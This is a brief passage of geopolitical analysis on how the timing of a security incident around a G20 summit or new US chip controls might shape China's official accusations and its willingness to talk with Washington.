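A week before the December G20 summit in Florida, which Xi plans to attend, officials would have a reason to say only that the investigation was continuing. Chen Yixin did not mention any attack before the September summit, which is weak evidence of such restraint.

If the incident happened a week after new American chip controls, Chinese officials might speak sooner and more harshly. The Harbin accusation came as a trade war was developing, but investigators could not identify a culprit from timing alone. The Nvidia summons showed that good relations do not reliably protect against accusations. The greater danger in a tense week is that Beijing would decline to talk, as it did over the balloon, and would not hear an honest explanation from Washington.
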